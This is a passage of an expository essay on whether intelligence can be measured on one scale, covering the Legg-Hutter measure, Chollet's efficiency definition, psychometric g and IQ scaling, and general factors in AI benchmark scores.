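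The formula ranks simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores low. A program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards scores higher, and one whose table goes back two turns scores higher still, because it can learn rules such as "alternate between up and down". Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores below even the simpler of these two programs, because chess is only one environment and not an especially simple one.

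AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the maximum score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, weights the hypotheses by simplicity, updates them as observations arrive, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI or calculate any agent's exact score, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Legg and Veness (2011) therefore looked for a practical substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Legg and Hutter did not know where people would score, but thought people might not be far above some machine-learning programs, because much of the brain is specialised for the human senses.

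### The choice of reference machine

The length of the "shortest program" for something depends on the programming language. In the theory, a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, sets the language. Any such machine can simulate any other given a translator program, so changing the machine changes a complexity by at most the length of a translator. This hardly matters for long strings, but each bit changes a weight by a factor of two, so a 20-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

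A small example shows how the choice of reference machine can affect a ranking. It uses a finite version of the formula that adds up weighted scores on a list of tasks, like the one in *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025). Suppose that on one reference machine, environment 1 has a complexity of one bit and environment 2 has a complexity of three, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. On another machine, the complexities are reversed.

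| | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score with weights 1/2 and 1/8 | Score with weights 1/8 and 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.2125 |
| Agent B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Agent A scores higher with the first reference machine and agent B with the second, though neither agent has changed. Choosing the machine therefore raises the same problem as deciding how much weight to give mathematics and writing. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided that the reference machines were simple.

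In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how badly AIXI can behave if the choice of reference machine is not restricted. For any behavior that a program can carry out, such as doing nothing, they showed how to construct a reference machine that gives a very large weight to an environment with a trap. As long as the agent does nothing, this environment behaves like the usual mixture of environments. If the agent ever does anything else, it never gets any reward again, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. An AIXI that uses these weights will do nothing unless it expects almost no reward from doing nothing. It never discovers that the trap isn't real, because it would have to risk the trap to find out.

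They proved several consequences for the intelligence score:

- An AIXI that uses one machine's weights can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score on another machine.
- For any AIXI, there is a machine on which it scores almost 0 while other agents score almost 1.
- For any agent that a computer can run, including one that does nothing, there is a machine on which it scores almost as high as any agent can.

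The second result has a short proof. If 99.9% of the weight is on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever, then AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

Prediction does not have this problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that changing the machine adds only a limited number of errors when the task is to predict a sequence. A predictor sees the next item even if it guessed wrong, but an agent's first action can rule out all its other options.

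Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural reference machine, so these machines can't simply be dismissed as rigged, although Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural. A definition could require a short translator to and from some trusted machine, but then somebody has to choose the trusted machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers a partial answer by requiring any natural class to exclude machines with arbitrary weights. For prediction, *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests agreeing on a "Schelling point", a machine that people would settle on because they expect others to do the same. A convention works well for length because changing from metres to feet never changes which of two things is longer, but changing the reference machine can change which of two agents is more intelligent.

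Even so, the proofs rely on machines designed to favour or punish a particular agent. They do not show that switching between two ordinary programming languages would change whether a person ranks as more intelligent than a worm. Legg and Hutter's hope that simple machines would give mostly similar results for highly intelligent agents could still be right, but it is unproven.

### A score that cannot pass 1

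No total reward exceeds 1, and the weights add up to at most 1, so universal intelligence cannot exceed 1 and cannot grow exponentially without limit. An agent that starts at 0.01 can double its score six times, to 0.64, but not a seventh time. Multiples of the score are also hard to interpret, because zero does not mean "no intelligence". Even an agent that acts at random scores above zero, since some environments reward every action.

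Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, wrote that at face value the upper bound on intelligence makes an intelligence explosion impossible, then used games to test this. In a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe, simple programs could learn perfect play, and after that more computing power would not make anyone more intelligent. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching every line to the end of the game is infeasible, so programs can keep improving without reaching it.

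Suppose a chess program's intelligence *I* rises steadily towards 1, where 1 is perfect play. If we report 1/(1 − *I*) instead, 0.9 becomes 10, 0.99 becomes 100, and the score goes to infinity as *I* approaches 1. Hutter thought the original scale was more plausible, because an extra 0.001 makes a program only slightly better. He thought the infinity probably did not correspond to a real intelligence explosion.

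But he also pointed out that in a society of agents close to AIXI, the one slightly ahead might get all the power, as a split second can decide a race. He admitted that the analogy was weak. The weights are another reason not to treat the score as a measure of power. An environment with a complexity of 100 bits has a weight of about 10<sup>−30</sup>, so an agent that went from useless to perfect in it would raise its score by at most that much. An agent with a high score can also do badly at a practical task. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which starts with no knowledge of Earth, although Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

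We therefore cannot infer from the score's upper bound how far machines could surpass people, which depends partly on where people are on the scale. Hutter doubted that people are near the top but could not rule it out.

Legg and Hutter now use the score loosely. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a Google DeepMind team that includes them both, describes machine intelligence as a continuum that ends in AIXI but calls its use of the score "not literal". The paper illustrates superintelligence as a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem. It adds that the abilities of real systems may be uneven, and that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent.

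### No free lunch

In 2017 François Chollet, the creator of the neural-network software Keras, published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that general intelligence does not exist, because the no-free-lunch theorem shows that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems.

The simplest case is predicting coin flips. Suppose that every possible sequence of heads (H) and tails (T) is equally likely. After HHH, the next flip is as likely to be T as H, and the same is true after a thousand heads. Half of the sequences that begin the same way continue with H and half with T, so any rule for guessing the next flip is right half the time on average. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes the general result, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s. Averaged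 over all yes-or-no classification problems, every learner gets 50% of unseen examples right.

If all problems count equally, then no agent is best, and a scientist scores the same as random guessing. Any score that ranks minds must give more weight to some problems than to others. But the theorem cannot show that people lack general intelligence in any useful sense, since the same reasoning would imply that they are no better than an octopus at physics.

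Defenders of general intelligence reply that the real world is nothing like this mixture, in which nearly all sequences have no pattern. At most about one in 500,000 strings of a given length has a program 20 or more bits shorter than itself, whereas real data usually compress well. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged them as images, and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks still found patterns that carried over to new examples. The language model GPT-3 also favoured simple number sequences over complex ones, and its larger versions did so more strongly. These datasets are not a random sample of all problems, since people presumably collected them expecting to find patterns. The results are still good evidence that different subjects do not each need their own kind of learner.

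Yudkowsky answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) with a series of predictors. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance works for one kind of coin. Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a chance of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails, so it can learn the bias of any coin. A person can also see the pattern in HTTHTTHTT, where Laplace's rule learns only that a third of the flips are heads. Solomonoff induction, the theoretical method of prediction behind AIXI, could learn any pattern that a short program generates. Each predictor is more general than the last in a world with patterns, and none need do much worse than guessing if the flips are truly random. This ranks predictors by generality, at least when the differences are large, but does not measure how much more general one is than another.

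Leike and Hutter proved a related result that does not require weighting problems equally. They showed that no agent dominates any other over all computable environments. If two agents ever choose differently in the same situation, one environment leads them to that situation and then rewards only the first agent's choice forever, and another does the same for the second agent's choice. A claim that one agent is "better at everything" must therefore refer to a narrower set of tasks. The result does not rule out Good's definition, which covers only the intellectual activities of people.

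By 2019 Chollet accepted that the problems that matter in our universe are not the equal mixture the theorem assumes, but he still thought that human intelligence is highly specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) also questions whether people are truly general. Yudkowsky answers that people still solve a much more general problem than an octopus does. If generality comes in degrees, the limits of human minds are no reason to think that machines cannot be more general.

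### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet's own definition is about learning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he objected that a developer can buy any level of skill with enough data or built-in knowledge. With unlimited examples, a program could master any video game by looking up the most similar situation it had seen and copying the right move. It would be very skilled and hardly intelligent at all. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is

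intelligence = average over tasks of *ω* × *θ* × Σ<sub>*C*</sub> *p*(*C*) × *GD* / (*P* + *E*)

Here *θ* is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, *ω* is the value of reaching that level, *C* is a course of training that gets the system to it, and *p*(*C*) is the probability of that course. *GD* is the generalization difficulty, roughly the part of the solution that the training does not supply. *P* is the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and *E* is the relevant new information it receives in training. *GD*, *P* and *E* are relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task.

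Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a difficulty of 0.6, and both start with knowledge of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.3, while the second misses much of what it is shown and needs 0.7. Leaving out the factors they share, the first scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5 and the second scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.7) = 0.75. "Twice as intelligent" therefore has a definite meaning, but only for this set of tasks. Chollet rejected Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale and wrote that the value of one range of tasks over another is "entirely subjective". His formula also measures program lengths on a fixed reference machine, so its scores depend on the choice of machine, as Legg and Hutter's do.

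Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes an online post in which Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". Chollet compares increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because once the ball is nearly round, any improvement is marginal. Efficient learning should have a limit. For example, picking out one of about a million equally likely possibilities takes at least 20 yes-or-no answers on average, so if a person needs 25, a perfect learner can save only five.

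In Towell's account of Chollet's view, people are already close to being the most efficient learners possible. In his 2019 paper, however, Chollet sees no reason to assume in advance that human efficiency is an upper bound. As evidence, Towell notes that people outscored machines on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles that Chollet designed to test his definition. But outscoring the machines of the time does not show how close people are to the best possible learner.

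Towell accepts the definition but objects that the optimum depends on the kind of problem. A notebook can store 500 variables, but a person can think about only around seven at once and may never notice a pattern that involves them all. Towell's example is AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. It solved a problem that had defeated people, but it is weaker evidence about efficiency because it learned from a large database of known proteins.

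*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the ARC puzzles might measure a talent for that type of puzzle. This objection applies to the test, and a broader test could answer it.

The main weakness of Chollet's argument against an intelligence explosion is that even a perfectly efficient learner gains skill from more experience, and a faster one gets through more experience in a year. Chollet counts speed and memory as separate from intelligence, and thinks people can mostly get the same advantages from tools. If he is right that efficiency has an optimum, it cannot increase without limit, but what machines can do might still grow enormously.

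### More speed or more intelligence

Hutter's 2012 paper separates a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. He quotes Yudkowsky's 1996 argument, which supposes that computing speed doubles every two years and that AI systems as capable as people take over the research. After two years they run twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes one year, the next takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, though Hutter expected physics to prevent that. The argument doesn't need a scale of intelligence, because the quantity that doubles is the number of operations per second.

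In a simulated world whose inhabitants are programs, whether anyone becomes more intelligent depends on what speeds up. If the inhabitants and their surroundings all speed up together, the only change they notice is that the world outside seems to slow down. If only an inhabitant's surroundings speed up, it has more information for each decision but less time to think. If only the inhabitant speeds up, it can think longer about each observation, which should improve its decisions, though there may be a limit to what anyone can work out from a fixed amount of information.

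Universal intelligence does not directly reward speed. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that the measure leaves out the agent's own computation. The environment waits for each action, so two programs that always choose the same actions get the same score, even if one takes a second and the other a century. But many programs choose better actions when they have more time. A chess program that searches further ahead usually plays better, and AIXI is the agent that Hutter's theory gives with unlimited computation. Hutter therefore found it hard to draw a clear line between speed and intelligence.

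Extra speed helps only if the program can make good use of it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists an argument by the computer scientist Toby Walsh that a dog would never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thought. Hutter likewise wrote that people are more intelligent than dogs, not faster. But AI researchers can already design better AI systems, so more speed would let them do it sooner.

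Hutter also considered what people outside the simulated world would see. If intelligence has an upper bound and humans are not far below it, outsiders could understand the inhabitants by recording them and playing the recording in slow motion. If the inhabitants had become far more intelligent as well as faster, slow motion would not be enough, just as a dog cannot follow a chess game however slowly it is played.

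## What tests of people show

Nobody can calculate a person's universal intelligence, but psychologists have spent more than a century giving people many different tests and studying how the scores correlate. Their results are the best evidence that intelligence is a single quantity, at least in people.

### Spearman's schoolboys

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman published experiments that included 33 boys at a preparatory school. He had their results in classics, French, English and mathematics, a rating of their musical talent, and a test of how small a difference in pitch they could hear. For each pair of measures he calculated the correlation, which is 1 if the two go together perfectly and 0 if one does not help predict the other. The pitch figures cover only the 22 boys who took music lessons, because practice greatly affects scores on that test.

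| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | |
| Loading on *g* | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. The sample was tiny, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes the correlations between mental tests as overwhelmingly positive across sets of tests, populations and cultures. The correlations are only tendencies, and Spearman noted that the best musician in the school was far from the top in his studies.

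Spearman concluded that different mental activities correlate because they all draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". Factor analysis, the statistical method that grew out of his work, treats each test result as a mixture of a general factor, *g*, and something specific to the test. A test's loading is its correlation with *g*, and if *g* is all that two tests have in common, the correlation between them equals the product of their loadings. The bottom row of the table gives the loadings from a later calculation. For classics and French, the product is 0.96 × 0.88 = 0.84, and the actual correlation is 0.83. For English and music, the product is 0.52, and the actual correlation is 0.51. The six loadings reproduce all fifteen correlations to within about 0.06.

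Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variance in its scores that *g* accounts for. In Spearman's table the average share is 63%. Krakauer reports that in modern sets of tests, the first principal component typically accounts for 40–60%. According to an article in The Psychologist, some of the rest comes from abilities that a few tests share, such as verbal ability, spatial ability, memory and speed, and some from more specific abilities. Spearman had already found one of these narrower groupings. His two Latin tests correlated with each other at 0.66 and his two French tests at 0.71, but the Latin tests correlated with the French ones at only 0.59.

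People's talents can be quite uneven even when one factor accounts for half the variance in test scores. Suppose a test's scores have a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of people score within 15 points of the average. If *g* accounts for half the variance, the standard deviation among people with the same *g* is still 10.6.

According to Krakauer, the *g* factors from independently built sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95. The choice of tests therefore makes little difference to how people rank overall, provided the tests are varied enough. These correlations weaken the objection that any single score depends on arbitrary weights. However, extracting *g* does not add evidence for a single cause, because any table of entirely positive correlations yields a general factor, whatever produced them.

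### Rival explanations of *g*

The simplest explanation is that *g* is a real property of the brain. Spearman thought of it as mental energy, and later candidates include processing speed, working memory and brain size. If one of these were the cause, increasing it would improve every ability at once. But van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues pointed out in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006) that psychologists had not generally accepted any of them as the single cause.

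Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, used dice to show that the pattern Spearman took as evidence of a general factor can arise without one. He made up ten "tests", each scored by adding up a set of dice. For each of 36 imaginary boys, he and his students threw 145 dice, of which 109 counted towards one test each and the other 36 towards two to five. The boys' marks still met Spearman's criterion for a general factor. Thomson calculated that even with a thousand boys, nobody could have distinguished these marks from marks produced by a real general factor. He warned readers not to conclude that general ability is a fiction, since the mathematics did not settle the question.

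Thomson had arranged those dice with care. *A gaggle of g's* traces how his theory developed by 1951 into one of "sampled bonds", in which the mind contains a great many small units and each test draws on some of them. This version needs no special arrangement. Suppose that there are *N* bonds, and that one test draws on a random fraction *p* of them and another on a random fraction *q*. The tests share about *N* × *p* × *q* bonds. By the formula Thomson used for his dice, the correlation is the number shared divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

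*Npq* / √(*Np* × *Nq*) = √*p* × √*q*

This is again the product of two loadings, √*p* and √*q*. On this theory, the classics results of Spearman's boys drew on 92% of their bonds and their music results on 42%, so the predicted correlation is 0.62, the same as with a single cause. *Measuring mental capacity* (2013) calls the two models "statistically indistinguishable", although they give very different accounts of how the brain works.

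Critics cite other evidence against Thomson's theory. Some very narrow tests load heavily on *g*, though in his theory they should draw on few bonds. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly, though the two tasks should share many bonds. Brain damage can also destroy one ability and spare the rest. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) report these objections in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, but doubt that all the findings are robust.

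Process overlap theory, which the psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, is more specific about what Thomson's units are. In this theory, each test question requires some general processes, such as controlling attention, and some that are specific to one kind of material, such as words. But no process is necessary for every question on every test, as *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* adds that strength in one general process cannot make up for weakness in another. Suppose a person solves a puzzle only if two general processes both work, and each works independently of the other. Someone whose processes work 90% and 30% of the time will solve such puzzles 27% of the time. Someone whose processes both work 60% of the time will solve them 36% of the time,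 although the two people have the same average.

A fourth explanation is that abilities help each other grow. For example, a child with a better memory learns better strategies, which in turn make memory more efficient. Van der Maas and colleagues compare this to lakes. Some lakes might be better than others in every respect, including water quality, plants and fish, because each part of a lake supports the rest. Biologists would not need a single hidden quantity to explain the differences.

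They simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. In their model, each ability grows towards a limit of its own, and the other abilities push it further. When growth stops,

final level of an ability = its own limit + *M* × (sum of the other abilities)

where *M* is the strength of the help. The limits were independent of each other, so no common cause gave anyone an advantage. With *M* at 0.05, the abilities still correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted the results well. In another run, abilities did not help each other but their limits were correlated, as they would be with a common cause. The correlations were again about 0.5, and a single factor fitted again. With neither help nor a common cause, the correlations were close to zero.

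More elaborate versions of these theories can make different predictions. For instance, if the abilities help each other in a circle, their correlations do not match those of any factor model. In their 2017 paper, van der Maas and colleagues fitted several models to results from a standard adult IQ test, and a version of mutual help fitted best. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) found less support for mutual help. It tested whether *g* becomes more prominent as children develop, as it should if abilities build each other up. Among 5,200 people aged two and a half to 90, *g* became only slightly more prominent up to about age ten, and much or all of that rise came from differences in the number of tests people took. Van der Maas and colleagues reject the study's premise, and they also think several of the explanations may be partly true.

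### Whether anyone could turn *g* up

Krakauer separates psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes it. More than a century of testing has established only the first. Van der Maas and colleagues compare thermometers with economic indexes. Several poor thermometers agree because temperature causes all their readings, and heating the room raises them all. An economic index also summarizes many numbers, but it does not cause companies to do well, and it rises only when they do. If *g* is like the index, nobody can increase it directly.

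In the mutual-help model, abilities could still rise together. In the simulation, the average limit was 3 and the average final level was 12. By the formula above, raising the limit of one ability from 3 to 4 raises that ability by 1.14 and each of the other fifteen by 0.19. Raising *M* from 0.05 to 0.06 has a much larger effect, lifting the average final level from 12 to 30, and from about 0.067 upwards the abilities never stop growing. Van der Maas and colleagues avoided such values because they considered them unrealistic for people. But mathematically, sixteen abilities can explode together with no general factor driving them, much as in Hanson's loop of mutually improving tools.

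Everyone in the simulation had the same *M*, so it could not explain why one person scored higher than another. This limitation applies to *g* in general, because *g* describes differences between people. Something that made everyone far more capable might have little to do with what makes some people more capable than others.

### How IQ turns ranks into numbers

IQ, short for intelligence quotient, was originally a ratio. Psychologists divided a child's "mental age" by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a 10-year-old who did as well as a typical 15-year-old had an IQ of 150. The method fails for adults, because a typical 60-year-old does not do twice as well as a typical 30-year-old.

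Modern tests use ranks instead. The test's makers give it to a large sample of people, then assign each rank the number it would have on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Suppose that on a test of 60 questions, half the sample gets fewer than 30 right, 84% get fewer than 40 and 97.7% get fewer than 44. Scores of 30, 40 and 44 then become IQs of 100, 115 and 130. Going from 100 to 115 takes ten more correct answers, but going from 115 to 130 takes only four. Equal gaps in IQ are equal distances along the bell curve but not necessarily equal differences in ability, which may be why Stevens put a question mark beside standard scores when he listed them as an interval scale.

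The bell curve also fixes how rare each score should be:

| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | People at or above this score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 in 2 |
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 190 | 6 | 1 in a billion |
| 200 | 6.67 | 1 in 76 billion |

With about eight billion people alive, the most intelligent of them would have an IQ of about 195, so an IQ of 200 or more has no human reference group. In practice, scores become hard to calibrate well below that, because a sample of 2,000 people will contain only about one person above 150. Test makers can extend the curve to give higher scores, but those scores are extrapolations rather than comparisons with people they have tested.

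The mean IQ of 100 is only a convention, so a person with an IQ of 150 is not 50% more intelligent than a person with an IQ of 100. With a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would score 833 and 500, and the first would seem 67% smarter. An IQ of 0 does not mean an absence of intelligence either. It is as far below average as 200 is above it, and about one person in 76 billion should score 0 or less.

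Single abilities may be easier to put on a ratio scale. Van der Maas and colleagues describe a model of test answers in which ability is the rate at which a person gathers evidence for the right answer, so someone with zero ability can only guess. The chance of a correct answer depends on ability divided by difficulty, so a person with twice another's ability does as well on a question twice as difficult, if both are equally careful. "Twice as good at arithmetic" therefore has a meaning within the model, but "twice as intelligent" would need a similar model for all abilities together. Arthur Jensen, a prominent defender of *g*, suggested that a test could measure even *g* on a ratio scale by using time as its unit.

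Bostrom gives the example of an AI with an IQ of 6,455 and argues that we could not tell from the score what the AI could do. The score is 424 standard deviations above the mean, so high that the bell curve predicts one such person in a population whose size is a number with nearly 39,000 digits. In the passage that MIRI quotes, Bostrom adds that the AI might not even have as much general intelligence as an ordinary adult, since it could be a bundle of special-purpose programs that were superb at IQ questions and not much else. In people, a high score is evidence of other abilities because the abilities correlate, and only tests of machines can show whether they also correlate in machines.

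### From mouse to Einstein

Krakauer notes that there is also evidence for *g* in mice, and that the dispute over whether *g* causes the correlations now extends to many species. But a general factor among mice only ranks mice against each other, so it cannot show how far the cleverest mouse is from an average person. Similarly, the rankings from two separate races cannot show who would win if all the runners raced together.

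In a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky placed a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein from left to right on a single line of intelligence, with the last two almost touching. He thought people see a huge gap between the village idiot and Einstein because they compare people only with one another. The spacing matters for the speed of an intelligence explosion, because if that gap is tiny, a machine that reached the village idiot's level might pass Einstein soon afterwards.

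The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right" of the diagram. Some of the blog's readers agreed, and others asked what the horizontal axis measured. No common test defines the distances, so which gap is larger depends on the scale. Suppose the four scored 1, 100, 1,000 and 3,000. The gap between the village idiot and Einstein would be 2,000, more than twice the 900 between the chimpanzee and the village idiot. On a logarithmic scale, where each factor of ten is one step, the order stays the same but the scores become 0, 2, 3 and 3.5, and the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is about half the size of the other.

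One reader proposed that the axis might measure either the effort needed to design each mind or what each mind can achieve in science and technology. On the first measure, the village idiot would be close to Einstein, because evolution took far longer to produce the differences between chimpanzees and people than the differences among people. On the second, Einstein might be far ahead. Yudkowsky accepted that the second case was less obvious, but he did not want to measure achievements, because an Einstein locked in an asylum would achieve less than an identical Einstein with a university post. A scale that counted how often someone had invented general relativity could also make the gap as large as one liked.

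He also imagined a virus that killed enough high-IQ people to move the whole IQ curve down by one standard deviation. He argued that the next generation would still have physicists, because people who would otherwise have managed a McDonald's would grow up thinking of themselves as bright and train for the job. That is probably true, but people who reached the old level of 145 would be about 43 times rarer, and the thought experiment does not show that the new physicists would make the same discoveries.

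Even how species rank depends on the task. A chimpanzee is probably better than an athletic person at choosing a route through the treetops, and bees can reportedly count to four or five, which some small children cannot. Yudkowsky's defenders can accept this, because people are plainly ahead of chimpanzees even without a scale for measuring intelligence. But much of that lead comes from accumulated knowledge, so it does not show how far apart one chimpanzee's mind and one person's mind are.

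MIRI has a separate argument that the distance between ordinary people and Einstein is short. If a single generation of random genetic shuffling can produce an Einstein, deliberate engineering should be able to go much further. This makes it likely that better minds than Einstein's are possible. It is weaker evidence that they are easy to design, because the shuffling also produced billions of other people, and nobody knows which differences made Einstein exceptional, as Davis objected in his review. Researchers can at least measure, one skill at a time, how long machines take to cross the human range. A chess program first won a tournament game against a person in 1967, and no program beat Kasparov in a match until thirty years later.

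## What correlations among AI benchmark scores show

Researchers study whether abilities correlate in AI models as they do in people by using benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. They treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test, then apply the same statistics psychologists use to find *g*.

Many of these studies report the share of variance that belongs to the first principal component, the single weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation among the models. If *K* benchmarks all correlate with each other at *r*, this share is

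(1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) / *K*

With five benchmarks, the first principal component explains 92% of the variance in scores if every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.9, and 60% if every pair correlates at 0.5. It still explains 20% if the benchmarks do not correlate at all, so the percentage means little without the number of benchmarks.

### One large factor

In an early study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. Scores on different tests correlated at 0.73 on average, and one general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, more than the 40–60% typical of people. The factor correlated at about 0.6 with model size, the number of adjustable values in a model's network. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call the factor achievement rather than intelligence, because it looked more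 like accumulated knowledge than skill at unfamiliar problems.

Studies of newer models found similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used July 2026 scores on 12 benchmarks and found that the first component captured 79.4% of the variance. Only 96 entries had scores on all 12, and some of these were the same model with a different setting for how long it reasons. Both studies took their scores from the leaderboard of the testing company Artificial Analysis, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

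Other researchers have found more than one factor. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. Zhu reports that Maimon and colleagues found eight in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. The number depends partly on the rule for deciding which factors are real. Zhu, like Haznitrama and colleagues, used a strict rule called parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than a table of random numbers of the same size would usually produce. Maimon and colleagues used a more lenient rule.

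The research group Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. If skills such as mathematics and coding were unrelated in these models, the second figure would be close to zero. But some pairs had only five models in common, so individual correlations are unreliable.

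Four of the 12 benchmarks imitate paid work, and Zhu also tested whether these four measure anything that the other eight do not. Two reasonable tests led to opposite conclusions. The structural test was whether the four form their own factor, and under the rule Zhu had set in advance, they do not. In the predictive test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. A simple average of the 11 explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores for paid work, while three separate factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but statistically clear, and using three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks. The improvement disappeared when Zhu used decision trees instead of linear formulas, but the trees were less accurate overall.

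The two tests can give different results because, in a table of 96 rows and 12 columns, a second factor must be fairly large before parallel analysis can distinguish it from chance, while a much smaller one can still improve predictions. One number therefore captures most of the differences among these models, and additional numbers capture a little more.

### Did the general factor weaken?

Krakauer examined whether the general factor has changed over time, using the published scores of 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the table is empty. For the 19 models that had scores on all of five main benchmarks, the first component captured 90% of the variance. The five were MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). Krakauer then left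 out GPQA Diamond and analysed each period separately:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

According to Krakauer, the factor peaked when every company was using bigger networks and more data, so that models improved at everything together, and it weakened when companies began to specialise. The last period brought reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a long series of steps before they answer. These models excelled at hard mathematics and science, while others still did well at recalling facts.

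The 64% figure is very weak evidence for this account because it comes from only four models. To see how large a first component could arise by chance, Krakauer shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times. With seven models and four benchmarks, the first component reached 64% in about one shuffle in 20, and with four models it would do so more often. The last row is therefore compatible with a strong general factor, a weak one or none. Krakauer acknowledges that the data from this period are too few to test.

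The fall between the two middle periods has more support. With GPQA Diamond included, the first component fell from 92% to 77%. But each period had only seven models, and with so few, a measured correlation of 0.9 is compatible with a true value from below 0.5 to almost 1. Some of the older benchmarks were also becoming too easy. When all the leading models get around 90% on a test, a few ambiguous questions can decide their order, and the test's correlations with other tests fall even if the underlying abilities still rise together.

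Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the scores. Seven of the ten correlations among the remainders were negative, which Krakauer took as a sign that improving one ability in a model weakens another. Most of this negative correlation comes from the subtraction itself. If we subtract a pupil's average mark from each of their five marks, the remainders add up to zero, so a pupil who is above their own average in one subject must be below it in another. If the five remainders vary equally, their average correlation is −0.25, and Krakauer's was −0.24.

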